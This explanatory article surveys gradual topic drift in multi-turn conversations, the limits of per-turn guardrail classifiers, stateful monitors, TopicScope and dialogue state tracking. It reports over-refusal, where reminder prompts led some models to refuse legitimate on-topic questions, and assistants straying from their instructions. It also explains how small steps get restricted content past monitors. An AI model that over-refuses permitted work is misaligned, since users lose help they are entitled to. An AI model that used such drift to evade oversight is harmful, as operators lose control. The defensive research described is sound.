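# Gradual topic drift in long conversations and the limits of classifying one turn at a time

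## How conversations drift and what a per-turn classifier sees

Topic drift is the movement of a conversation's subject over several turns, whether or not anyone intends it. It happens constantly, both between people and with chatbots, and is usually harmless. It becomes a problem when a conversation reaches a subject that a company has barred its chatbot from discussing, in steps so small that no single message looks off-limits. The usual safeguard is a second model that checks the messages between user and assistant. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, describe most such models as designed to judge a prompt or a reply in isolation. A model that works this way can pass every message in a conversation even when it would have blocked a single request for the same outcome.

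A turn is one message, from the user or the assistant, and an exchange is a user message and the reply to it. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) defines a conversation as a list of messages, each tagged with its sender's role. It distinguishes a single label for the whole conversation, safe or unsafe, from a new risk score that the detector outputs at every turn. An error rate for turns is therefore a different quantity from an error rate for conversations, and for the same monitor the two can differ by a factor of nearly forty.

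### Policies, scores and thresholds

A topic policy is a written statement, sometimes very short, of what an assistant may and may not discuss. In Amazon Web Services' *GuardrailTopic* documentation, a denied topic consists of a name, a definition of at most 200 characters and some example prompts. A sample policy in NVIDIA's *Topic Control* forbids a customer-service agent from giving information on other companies' products, among other things. A topic can be restricted because it is outside the assistant's purpose, like tax advice from a phone company, or because it is harmful, like instructions for a weapon. Drift works the same way in both cases, but missing it is much more serious when the topic is harmful.

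A classifier turns a message into a number. In OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, each category of content gets a number from 0 to 1. A higher number means the model is more confident that the content belongs in that category, not that the content is more severe. The guide's sample output for a single frame of a war film gives 0.86 for violence and close to zero for most other categories.

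The threshold is the score at which the system responds. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, which documents a check on whether messages stay within a business's scope, uses 0.7 in its example. Developers choose the response separately, such as a refusal, a warning or human review, and the moderation guide tells them to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks.

No threshold is correct in itself, because a lower one catches more unsafe conversations but also flags more harmless ones. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a steep tradeoff. Thresholds that caught about half of the unsafe conversations misclassified a large fraction of the harmless ones, and cutting the false positive rate to 4.9% meant catching only 18.1% of the unsafe ones.

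### A billing conversation

Suppose a telecom company runs an assistant for billing questions, and its policy bars tax advice. A per-turn classifier is a model that labels one message or one exchange without using the earlier conversation. Here, it scores each user message for "asks for tax advice" and flags anything at 0.5 or above. A customer who isn't trying to manipulate the assistant then has the conversation below. The scores are invented to show the mechanism.

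| Request | What the customer asks | What the reply gives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why the March bill has a late fee | The date on which a card payment failed | 0.01 |
| 2 | Whether to move the number to a business line, since the card belongs to a small business | How business lines work | 0.03 |
| 3 | For an itemised invoice for the year so far | The invoice | 0.05 |
| 4 | How much of the usage was calls to clients | 60% | 0.09 |
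| 5 | Which charges on the invoice are for the business | Line rental and data plan, but not the late fee | 0.21 |
| 6 | Which of them a business would normally write off | Rental and data, in proportion to business use | 0.38 |
| 7 | For 60% of those charges, added up | $432 | 0.06 |
| 8 | "And for last year?" | $410 | 0.02 |

If the customer had opened with "How much of my phone bill can I deduct from my taxes?", the classifier might have scored the question at 0.95 and the assistant would have declined. Instead, after eight exchanges the customer has the answer for this year and last, and none of the customer's messages scored above 0.38. A classifier that also scored replies would have had a better chance of flagging the conversation at the sixth exchange, but no chance at the eighth, where the reply is a dollar figure.

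### Why the classifier misses it

One reason is that the classifier lacks context. The eighth request, "and for last year?", correctly scores only 0.02 because, on its own, it could be about rainfall. It repeats a tax question from earlier in the conversation, which a per-turn classifier doesn't see.

Messages like this are common. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter* (2019) examined 2,000 conversations from Chinese social media and found that 52.4% of utterances left something out, 33.5% referred back to something, and fewer than 30% did neither. In *RiSAWOZ* (2020), a collection of task dialogues, which are closer to a billing chat, 30.5% of user utterances had omissions and 26.3% referred back. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied real chatbot conversations of five to ten exchanges and found that 36.4% of user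 turns were self-contained. These figures measure how often messages depend on context, not how often a per-turn classifier misses something, because some context-dependent messages, such as "Make it shorter", are ones no monitor needs to understand.

Missing context is also the easiest of the failures to fix. Huang and colleagues found that a model given only the latest exchange often answered as well as one given the entire history, and a monitor might well benefit from the same small amount of context. That would not be enough for the billing assistant, however, because the exchange just before "and for last year?" is a multiplication, and the write-off question comes one exchange earlier.

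Small steps, however, can get past a per-turn classifier because the earlier conversation lets a customer ask a restricted question without using the words that would give it away. After ten minutes discussing invoices, a customer no longer has to say "tax". "Which of them would a business normally write off?" is a tax question that looks like bookkeeping, and the classifier scores it 0.38. The classifier also has no record that the conversation is moving, but that alone would be harmless, because it would still flag an openly restricted question however gradually the conversation had reached it.

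Watching for changes of subject doesn't help much either. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) cites the usual definition of this task, which is deciding whether the user's current turn changes the topic compared with the preceding turns. Labelling schemes tend not to count small changes. Under the instructions in *Def-DTS* (2025), a method for cutting dialogues into topics, developing a conversation into a similar sub-topic is not a shift, and nearly every step from the business line to the write-offs would count as that kind of development.

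Larger jumps in topic are easier to detect but mean very little, because harmless users change topic all the time. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified user messages in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and found that 40.4% were new requests, some unrelated to the first. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) had to split long ChatGPT and Gemini histories by topic before analysing them, because users changed topic within them.

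The last reason is that each piece can be permitted when the whole is not. Without the sixth request in the table, the customer still learns which charges belong to the business, what share of the usage was for clients, and the product of the two. That is most of a tax deduction, though no message from either side mentions tax. Whether the phone company should mind is debatable, since the billing data is all the customer's own, but assembling an answer on a dangerous subject in the same way would clearly be a problem.

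Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a definition that covers this case and the others. Let *g* be the risk score of a turn taken by itself and τ the threshold for turns. A conversation shows what they call conversational risk accumulation if

- the conversation as a whole violates the policy;
- the largest *g* of any turn stays below τ;
- some other scoring function *G*, which also uses the earlier turns, reaches its own threshold θ.

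The final condition matters because it excludes conversations in which nothing in the transcript would reveal a problem. A classifier could not detect these even if it remembered every earlier turn.

Asking for something piece by piece is no evidence of bad faith, because ordinary users do it too. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched the user turns of 8,133 real conversations for nine kinds of explicit cue, such as a budget, a location or a request for a comparison. In conversations with at least one cue, the final prompt contained all the cues from that conversation only about 26% of the time. No single turn contained them all in 32.2% of the commercial conversations and 24.9% of those from a public dataset. Tannenbaum works for a company, Aiso, and is interested in AI search rather than misuse, and the keyword rules are crude. Still, the finding suggests that it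 would be hard to identify bad users by how they spread a request over turns.

### Topic, intent and the information delivered

Studies of drift measure different things under similar names. A reader can more or less identify the topic, or what the words are about, from the transcript, but it is harder to identify the intent, or what the user wants to achieve. The billing customer may be filling in a tax return or working out what to charge a client, and would make mostly the same requests in either case. Tannenbaum points out that "intent" can mean a private goal, a topic, a type of speech act, a current preference or an annotator's category, and refers instead to what the user has explicitly stated.

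The information delivered depends on the assistant. If the sixth reply had said that an accountant could advise on write-offs, the topic and the customer's intent would have been the same, but the customer would have received no tax advice from that exchange. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that a series of questions on a dangerous subject may stay safe while the assistant keeps to general guidance, but become harmful if the candidate response (the reply written but not yet delivered to the user) supplies the working details. A monitor that receives only the user's messages cannot distinguish these cases, so it must either block too much or let too much through. Their monitor looks for the closure turn, the first turn at which delivering the reply would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim.

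The distinction also affects how monitors are scored. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* warns that some datasets label a conversation as bad when the user attempts a jailbreak, and others only when the assistant complies. Two monitors can therefore have equal accuracy, one on each kind of dataset, while detecting different things.

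### Three designs

A per-turn classifier receives only the newest message or exchange. It costs little to run, and some people choose it for other reasons. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains how a developer can evaluate the user's input without the conversation history. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) withheld the history from its classifier so that earlier turns would not influence the rating of a later reply. Leaving out the history is a reasonable way to grade replies but a poor way to catch drift.

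A full-history classifier receives the whole transcript for each decision. *TRACE* (2026) built one by making two small changes to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that the paper describes as originally scoring individual messages. *TRACE* supplied the full conversation and added an instruction that a message benign on its own is unsafe if the conversation is steering toward harm.

A classifier that reads the full history at every turn processes the same exchanges repeatedly. Over a 50-exchange conversation, it processes one exchange, then two, and so on up to 50, for a total of 1,275, while a per-turn classifier processes only 50. Caching avoids some of this repetition. Language models also tend to underuse material in the middle of a long text. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped children's game chat into 50-line conversations partly for this reason.

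A common compromise is to classify a window of recent turns. One of OpenAI's checks includes up to ten turns by default, and a developer can lower that to one. In the billing assistant's conversation, a ten-message window ending with "and for last year?" starts at the reply to the third request, so it includes the write-off question but not the switch to a business line.

The remaining design is stateful. The monitor keeps a compact record of the conversation so far, called a conversation state, and updates it after each turn. It bases each decision on both the record and the new turn, and the computation per turn stays roughly constant. After the seventh exchange in the billing conversation, the record might show that a small-business customer has asked what can be written off and has been given the business share for this year. With that context, "and for last year?" is plainly a tax question.

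The record can also be a running number, but an average won't work. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that if every turn scores below the threshold, the average stays below it too, however long the conversation lasts. In the billing example, the average is 0.11.

The weakness of keeping a state is that anything left out of the record is lost. Somewhat encouragingly, Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as those from the full history, and their shortened histories used roughly an eighth of the context. But they tested how well a model answers the next question, and a summary can be good enough for that while omitting a figure that a monitor needs.

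Mishra and colleagues compared the two designs that use history, full-transcript classifiers and stateful models. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen bad conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On synthetic conversations, full-transcript classifiers scored about 1. On 972 conversations with human-written user messages, the full-transcript classifiers Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.997 and 0.695, while their own stateful model scored 0.919. The gap between the two full-transcript classifiers is far larger than the gap between the stateful model and Qwen3Guard. All 972 conversations had just three user turns, too few to strain memory.

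### The arithmetic of false alarms

Checking every turn gives a monitor many chances to be wrong. If a per-turn classifier flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless conversation of *n* turns passes without a flag is 0.99 to the power *n*. For 50 turns that is about 0.61, so the classifier flags about 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations at least once. To reduce this to 1% of conversations, it could flag at most about one harmless turn in 5,000.

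Fifty turns is long for a chat. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of 8 turns for its own conversations and 2 for both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. The same classifier flags about 8% of harmless conversations at 8 turns and about 2% at 2 turns. False positives accumulate mainly in long conversations, which also have the most room to drift.

Real errors cluster rather than occurring independently, because a harmless conversation about tax law will set off a tax classifier repeatedly while a hundred others never do. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of turns in 50-turn conversations, the share of conversations with at least one false flag could range from 1%, if every turn in the affected conversations is flagged, to 50%, if no conversation is flagged more than once.

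*Beyond Unsafe Detection* reports results on 587 harmless conversations chosen because they resemble harmful ones. A probe meant to pick out the turns responsible for a failure marked 731 of the 3,683 user turns, or 19.8%. With a little over six user turns per conversation, independent errors at that rate would mark at least one turn in about three-quarters of conversations. A detector that judged each conversation as a whole avoided this compounding but still flagged 120 of the 587, or 20.4%, which is a high false positive rate.

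Bad conversations are rare, which causes a separate problem that more context can't fix. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 80% of the bad ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million conversations include 100 bad ones, so the monitor raises about 80 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. This may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer look, because only about 1% of conversations are flagged. If an alarm ends the conversation, the company cuts off about 125 harmless users for each bad one it catches.

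Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network producing a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits such systems, and expected staff to soon learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100.

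Published results for conversation monitors can overstate how often alarms would be correct in real use, because test sets contain a far higher share of bad conversations than real traffic likely does. Corll's monitor caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations, and 81.5% of its alarms were correct. But 588 of the 10,654 test conversations were attacks, about 1 in 18. If 1 in 10,000 were attacks, the same monitor would raise about 91 true alarms and 12,000 false ones per million conversations, so under 1% of its alarms would be correct.

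Better detection barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Catching all 100 bad conversations instead of 80 adds 20 true alarms to the existing 10,000. For half the alarms to be real at 80% detection, the monitor could flag only one harmless conversation in 12,500. To meet that limit while judging 50 turns one at a time, with independent errors, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless turn in 625,000.

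## Keeping a single-purpose assistant on topic

Many companies deploy a language model to do one job, such as answering billing questions or booking appointments. They want it to decline everything else, mainly because off-topic answers cost money to generate and straying into medical or legal advice can cause compliance problems. Off-topic questions are probably far more common than dangerous ones, and a wrong refusal usually only annoys a customer. The rarity of bad conversations therefore matters less here than in misuse monitoring, but gradual drift is just as hard to detect.

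### How a topical guardrail works

A guardrail is a check that runs outside the assistant's model, so a company can change it without retraining the assistant. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one that Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used internally since September 2024.

The process starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the assistant's scope. Any user message irrelevant to those instructions counts as off-topic. The developers also list awkward cases in advance, such as very short messages and messages in several languages.

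Before launch there are no real user messages to train on, so a large language model writes the training data. It generates system prompts for many kinds of assistant and, for each prompt, some user messages that fit the assistant's scope and some that don't. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, but used only a small part of them in their experiments.

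A much smaller classifier then learns to predict, from a system prompt and a user message, whether the message is off-topic. It outputs a probability. If the probability is above a threshold, typically between 0.4 and 0.6 at the agency, the assistant refuses or offers guidance instead of answering.

The best version caught 99% of the off-topic messages in 17,201 synthetic pairs held back for testing, and 99% of its flags were correct. A fixed cut-off on the similarity between the two texts caught only 42%. Half the pairs were on-topic, so these figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 1% of on-topic messages, the same rate as in the earlier false-alarm example.

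The classifier takes one user message and the system prompt as input. The off-topic messages are abrupt, such as a request for a Python program sent to a healthcare policy assistant, and no test item includes an earlier conversation from which the subject could drift. Adding the phone company's instructions would not help the classifier interpret "And for last year?" without the earlier turns of the billing conversation. Chua and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

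### Dialogue rules and distractors

Two earlier projects from NVIDIA do use the conversation. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source toolkit that lets developers write rules for how a dialogue should go. A language model first summarises each user message in a short standard phrase. If the phrase matches one of the developer's rules, that rule determines the next step, and otherwise the model chooses it. The model then writes a reply that carries out the step, such as saying that it cannot answer a political question.

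The toolkit processes user messages one at a time, but it tracks which rules are active, so earlier messages can affect how it handles later ones. This helps with drift only if the developer has anticipated where the conversation will go. To stop the billing customer, a developer would need a rule for tax questions, and the language model would have to classify "Which of them would a business normally write off?" as a tax question. The published test of these topical rules used 231 customer messages from a banking dataset, covering 77 kinds of request, to check whether the toolkit interpreted and responded to each one correctly. The messages were not part of conversations, so the test did not measure how well the rules handle drift.

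In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) instead trained the assistant itself. A language model wrote 1,080 conversations of about 20 turns each, in nine domains such as health, banking and travel. For each conversation, it also wrote five distractors (user messages outside the assistant's scope) and chose where to insert them. The assistant then learned to answer every distractor with a stock refusal. It judges one user message at a time, but with the whole conversation up to that point as context.

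Most of the synthetic distractors are abrupt, such as a user asking how to get a pilot's licence after booking a flight. Sreedhar and colleagues recognised this weakness. They noted that after a flight to Miami is confirmed, a request for a book recommendation is easy to spot, while a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural continuation. They asked two dialogue experts to write harder distractors for 20 banking conversations. GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74% of the synthetic distractors but only 52.5% of these. The deflection rate of a model fine-tuned on the GPT-4 version of the dataset fell from 99% to 75%.

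Even the beach question, however, leaves the permitted subject in one message. A conversation that drifts may have no such message, and neither test set contains this gradual movement. Some later work uses the same format. *EnSToM* (2025), for example, adjusts a model's internal activity to keep it on topic and tests this method on distractors from this dataset.

Sreedhar and colleagues found that a long conversation can weaken an assistant's refusals even when everything before the distractor is on topic. They inserted distractors at different points in 20 conversations. Before fine-tuning, their model engaged with 22% of the distractors placed at the first turn and 86% of those placed at the ninth. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose only from 14% to 19%, and the fine-tuned model's rate never exceeded 2%.

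Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) found a similar but smaller effect in *OffTopicEval*. When they put ordinary banking questions before an off-topic one, most of the models they tested became less likely to refuse the off-topic question, although Qwen-3 still refused about 99% of the time.

An assistant's earlier mistake can affect its later refusals more than earlier on-topic questions do. When Lei and colleagues began a conversation with an HR assistant wrongly answering an off-topic question, its refusal rate for plainly off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0% with Llama 3.3 and from 99.9% to 80.6% with Qwen-3. The rate barely changed with Mistral and rose slightly with Gemma 3. These models are all more than a year old, and the follow-up questions changed the subject abruptly rather than gradually. If gradual drift has the same effect, an assistant that fails to refuse one off-topic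 question becomes more likely to answer the next.

### TopicScope: a label for every token

A guardrail that labels finished replies can detect a change of subject only after the assistant has written it. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) present TopicScope, which labels the topic of every token (a word or piece of a word) as the assistant writes. Topic segmentation, by contrast, usually divides existing text. The paper's motivating example is a telecom billing assistant that should avoid tax and legal advice.

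TopicScope reads the model's internal activity rather than its text. At each token, every layer of the model holds a list of numbers representing what the model has computed so far. The list has 1,152 numbers in Gemma 3 1B, the smaller of the two models tested. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it can contribute to many unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, here with 16,384 entries, almost all of them zero. If *h* is the original list, the autoencoder computes

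*f* = σ(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are learned numbers and σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A second step tries to rebuild *h* from *f*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many entries at once, and as a result many entries come to respond to one recognisable concept. These entries are called features. One might be active mainly when the text concerns refunds, for instance, and another when it concerns court cases.

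Mallagundla and Patel used existing autoencoders for the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B. In the compact version of TopicScope, they kept 150 features per layer, or about 1,500 total. They then trained a small detector to predict each token's topic from the features at that token and earlier ones. They tried three kinds of detector, which differ mainly in how they use earlier tokens.

The monitor was trained on finished text, although it is meant to run while the model is writing. This works because a model like Gemma computes a token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so they are the same whether the model is reading the token or has just written it.

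### What TopicScope was tested on

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the 10,000 synthetic records used for training and testing. Each record has a short prompt about one to four topics and a reply of about 675 words that covers them in order. The seven topics are enterprise documents, general news, customer service, legal, financial, HR and healthcare. In one record, the user asks for recent climate and technology news, then for help with a duplicate charge, then for an internal memo.

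About four-fifths of the records cover more than one topic. Of these, 40% mark each change with a phrase such as "On a separate note" and 35% use a lighter connection. In the remaining 25%, the changes are unmarked, and the reply either starts the new topic directly or reaches it through a person, company or object that both passages mention. These unmarked changes are the closest examples of gradual drift in the data, but the overall scores combine all three styles.

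The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven topics. A topic's F1 combines the share of its tokens that the detector finds with the share of the detector's labels for that topic that are correct. On 1,500 test records, detectors using autoencoder features scored between 87.4 and 97.3 out of 100. The low end came from choosing features only because they were highly active. When Mallagundla and Patel chose a fixed set of features that distinguished the topics, every detector scored between 94.9 and 96.8.

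These scores are high for a seven-way choice, but they reveal little about how precisely the monitor locates a change. The replies average about 820 tokens and contain fewer than two changes, so an otherwise perfect detector that caught every change 20 tokens late would mislabel only about 4% of tokens. A company that wants to cut off tax advice may accept a delay of a sentence. Isolated errors would be more of a nuisance, because 4% is about 33 tokens per reply, and a company that stopped a reply at the first restricted label could interrupt many harmless ones.

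The detectors also worked on Gemma's own replies. With features chosen per token or with the help of topic labels, they assigned 90% to 98% of tokens to a topic that the user had requested. They were probably not just ignoring the reply and naming any topic in the prompt, which would also give a perfect result on this measure. When Mallagundla and Patel removed a topic from the reply but left it in the prompt, the detectors assigned only 1% to 4% of tokens to it on average.

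They also reordered passages, replaced passages with others on the same topic, and inserted jokes or small talk between topics. None of these changes lowered macro-F1 by more than 5 points, but that score excluded the inserted text. TopicScope has no label for "none of these", so it had to assign the jokes to one of its seven topics, usually general news. The only possible warning was a drop in the detector's confidence. With the best combination of detector and features, a randomly chosen genuine token got a higher confidence score than an inserted one 92% of the time. With the worst, this fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. The 5-point figure therefore shows that off-topic text does little damage to the labels around it, but it doesn't measure whether the monitor catches the off-topic text.

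Removing the autoencoder made little difference to accuracy. The same detectors trained directly on Gemma's internal numbers scored between 94.9 and 97.5, and 97.5 was the highest score in the study. The autoencoder can make the detector smaller. With a fixed set of features, a detector has 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters for either Gemma model, while one using the raw numbers has 4.0 to 9.8 million for the smaller model and 7.6 to 20.7 million for the larger. But the best autoencoder scores, 97.3 and 97.1, came from choosing different features for every token, which loses the size advantage because it requires a detector of 17 million parameters. The autoencoder also lets people inspect the features to see what a detector relies on.

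The main limitation is that every record contains only one prompt and one reply. TopicScope locates changes within a reply, and its tests do not measure drift over many turns. The billing conversation can drift without any single reply changing subject. The seven topics are also too broad to catch this drift, since bookkeeping and tax advice would probably both count as financial.

The design might still suit longer conversations. Gemma's internal numbers at each token depend on everything earlier in the transcript, so when an assistant writes "$410", those numbers may still carry some trace of the write-off question two exchanges before. It's unclear whether a detector trained on single replies could use that trace. Mallagundla and Patel suggest training next on multi-turn conversations from deployed assistants. Anthropic already uses detectors that read a model's internal activity to look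 for misuse, which is a different task with fewer labels.

### Evidence from longer and real conversations

Few tests of topical guardrails use real multi-turn traffic. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose guardrails block requests for unauthorised products, among other things. Its developers tested the input guardrails on thousands of attack prompts and harmless examples, and the output guardrails on customer messages paired with good and bad replies. Both tests are useful before launch, but neither tracks the subject across the turns of a conversation.

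Simulated conversations are an alternative, but their usefulness depends on how drift is measured. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) uses a language model to invent follow-up questions, mostly in conversations of two to four turns. It measures topic drift as the number of different intents divided by the total number, so a five-turn conversation with four different intents scores 0.80. This measures variety, so a customer with four unrelated billing questions would score high, possibly higher than one who moved slowly toward tax advice.

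*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of real conversations, though it includes no topical guardrail. In the study, 80 older adults talked to a voice assistant built on GPT-4o. Each session had one purpose, such as a mental health check-in or planning for physical wellness, and the assistant's instructions set out what it should and should not do. In 449 sessions, 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns (10.5%) departed from those instructions.

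In five of the six session types, departures were rare early on and peaked later. In the physical wellness sessions, they rose from 3% of assistant turns in the first tenth of a session to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. If this pattern is general, a company that tests only the opening exchanges will underestimate how often its assistant goes off topic.

Viranda and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because the drift labels, which another language model assigned, agreed less well with human labels than its other labels did. They did not formally test the change over time. Their definition of drift is also broader than topic drift and includes, for example, giving advice during a session meant only for assessment. The most common kinds were disallowed actions and boundary violations. The study shows an assistant straying from its job in real conversations, but not whether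 a guardrail would have detected it.

### The cost of refusing too much

An operator can always catch more off-topic messages by having the assistant refuse more often, but it may then also refuse questions it should answer. Lei and colleagues measured both effects by setting up 21 single-purpose assistants and giving them questions within their scope and exam questions from unrelated subjects. They then added a reminder after each user message to focus on the system prompt. The table gives the English results without and with the reminder.

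| Model | Off-topic questions refused | In-scope questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 70% → 98% | 100% → 98% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 82% → 100% | 85% → 86% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 84% → 99% | 95% → 84% |
| Mistral (24B) | 100% → 100% | 73% → 80% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 94% → 97% | 74% → 37% |
| GPT-5 | 98% → 99% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99% → 100% | 97% → 57% |

The reminder clearly helped Llama and Qwen-3. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite much less useful, because the assistant refused only about one percentage point more of the off-topic questions and stopped answering two in five of the on-topic ones. A company that measured only off-topic refusals would have seen this as an improvement. Stronger models can do well on both measures without a reminder. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of the off-topic questions and answered 99.8% of the on-topic ones.

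But these questions are unusually easy to sort, because three annotators had to agree that each in-scope question belonged, and the off-topic ones came from exams in subjects such as astronomy. Lei and colleagues did not test questions that fall between the two, such as a customer's legitimate side question.

The experts' distractors in *CantTalkAboutThis* do cover this middle ground, and a bank might well want some of them answered. One customer who is closing an account asks how many transactions are still pending. Another, who is asking about foreign currency, wants to know whether a Japanese visa application requires proof of where the money came from. Answering either question counts as a failure in the dataset. The pending transactions are plainly relevant to closing the account, so a model that scores well on these distractors may be stricter than a sensible bank would want.

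A stricter model's wrong deflections also add up over a conversation. The model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained with GPT-4 data deflected 75% of these harder distractors and wrongly deflected 0.5% of on-topic turns. The same base model trained with data from Mixtral, another language model, deflected 95% of the distractors but also 3.3% of on-topic turns. Their conversations average ten user messages. If errors were independent, the first model would wrongly deflect at least one message in about 5% of on-topic conversations of that length, and the second in about 28%.

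The harm from a refusal also depends on how the assistant declines. Sreedhar and colleagues also experimented with replies that acknowledge a side question and lead back to the task, which are less abrupt than a stock refusal. The agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* can pass a customer to a specialist phone line when the chat is no longer suitable, for example because the customer seems vulnerable. It also blocks every message that is not in English, even if the question is relevant.

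## How dialogue systems track state and topic changes

Most guardrails for single-purpose assistants don't keep a running estimate of what the user wants. Researchers working on telephone booking systems needed one long before language models, because callers rarely give the cuisine, area and price in one sentence, and the speech recogniser often gets part of what they say wrong. Their solution, dialogue state tracking, is a well-developed form of conversation state. Other researchers have worked on the related problem of finding where a conversation changes subject.

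### Slots, values and beliefs

A booking system represents a request as a set of slots, such as area and price, each of which takes a value, such as west or cheap. Williams, Henderson and colleagues (2014), in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series*, describe the tracker as the component that estimates the user's goal from the whole conversation so far. A caller who wants a cheap restaurant in the west of the city has the goal {price=cheap, area=west} in the notation of *AgentGraph* (2019), and the system uses this goal to search a database.

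A fixed list, the ontology, defines the slots. In *YARBUS* (2015), a rule-based tracker, it also defines the acceptable values for each slot.

Because speech recognition is unreliable, the tracker keeps a probability for each possible value instead of committing to one. These probabilities are called its belief. The restaurant tracker in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking for Task-Oriented Dialog* (2017) keeps probabilities for three slots (area, food type and price range) and updates them after every user turn. *Fully Statistical Neural Belief Tracking* (2018) adds two entries to each slot's list of values, one for a user who has no preference and one for a user who hasn't mentioned the slot.

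The classic update comes from Bayes' rule, and *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) sets out the ingredients. The state *s* includes what the user really wants, which the system can't observe. The observation *o* is what the recogniser heard, and *a* is what the system last said or did. If *b*(*s*) is the belief before a turn, the belief afterwards is

*b′*(*s′*) = *k* × P(*o* | *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

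where the sum runs over every possible earlier state *s*, and *k* is whatever number makes the new beliefs add up to 1. In words, the tracker first allows for the chance that the user's goal has changed since the last turn. It then multiplies the belief in each goal by how likely that goal was to produce what the recogniser just heard.

Suppose a caller is equally likely to want any of three areas of a city. The recogniser outputs "west" 60% of the time when the caller wants the west, 30% when the caller wants the east and 10% when the caller wants the centre. If it outputs "west", the system's belief that the caller wants the west rises from 33% to 60%. If the system asks the caller to repeat the area and the recogniser outputs "west" again, the belief rises to 78%. This calculation assumes that the caller's goal hasn't changed and that the recogniser's errors on the two attempts are independent.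 If the caller's accent makes "east" sound like "west" every time, the second output adds almost no information and 78% is too high.

In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) value the POMDP approach because it is robust to recognition errors, but note that exact versions are computationally intractable. A form with ten slots, each with ten possible values, has ten billion possible states, so trackers usually keep a separate belief for each slot.

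Later trackers learned the update from data. One version in *Fully Statistical Neural Belief Tracking* mixes the old belief with an estimate *y* from the latest turn:

*b*ₜ = λ*y*ₜ + (1 − λ)*b*ₜ₋₁.

This suits bookings, where the caller's latest words should usually take precedence. Like any average, it detects drift poorly. With λ at 0.5 and a starting belief of zero, the belief would peak at 0.26 on the scores from the billing conversation, lower than the 0.38 that the sixth request scored alone.

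### Scoring a tracker

The Dialog State Tracking Challenges, which began in 2013, gave researchers their first shared test data and measures. The second challenge added users who change their goals partway through a conversation (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*). In a later review, Williams, Raux and Henderson link the series to a move from generative to discriminative trackers. A generative tracker models how each goal would produce the words the system hears, as Bayes' rule requires, while a discriminative tracker learns to predict the goal directly from the conversation.

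MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations about tasks such as finding hotels and booking trains, later became a standard test. The main measure is joint goal accuracy, which *Beyond More Context* (2025) defines as the share of turns at which the predicted state exactly matches the correct one. A turn with even one wrong slot therefore counts as wrong. If a tracker gets each slot right 95% of the time and errors are independent, its joint goal accuracy is 77% with five slots and 60% with ten.

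An uncorrected mistake lowers joint goal accuracy more the earlier it occurs, because the state is cumulative. If a tracker gets the area wrong at the second turn of a ten-turn booking, never corrects it and makes no other mistake, its state is wrong at nine of the ten turns and its joint goal accuracy is 10%. The same mistake at the tenth turn would leave accuracy at 90%. A tracker that rereads the whole conversation at each turn may recover from an early mistake, but one that reads only its own last record and the new turn can't recover until the user mentions the area again.

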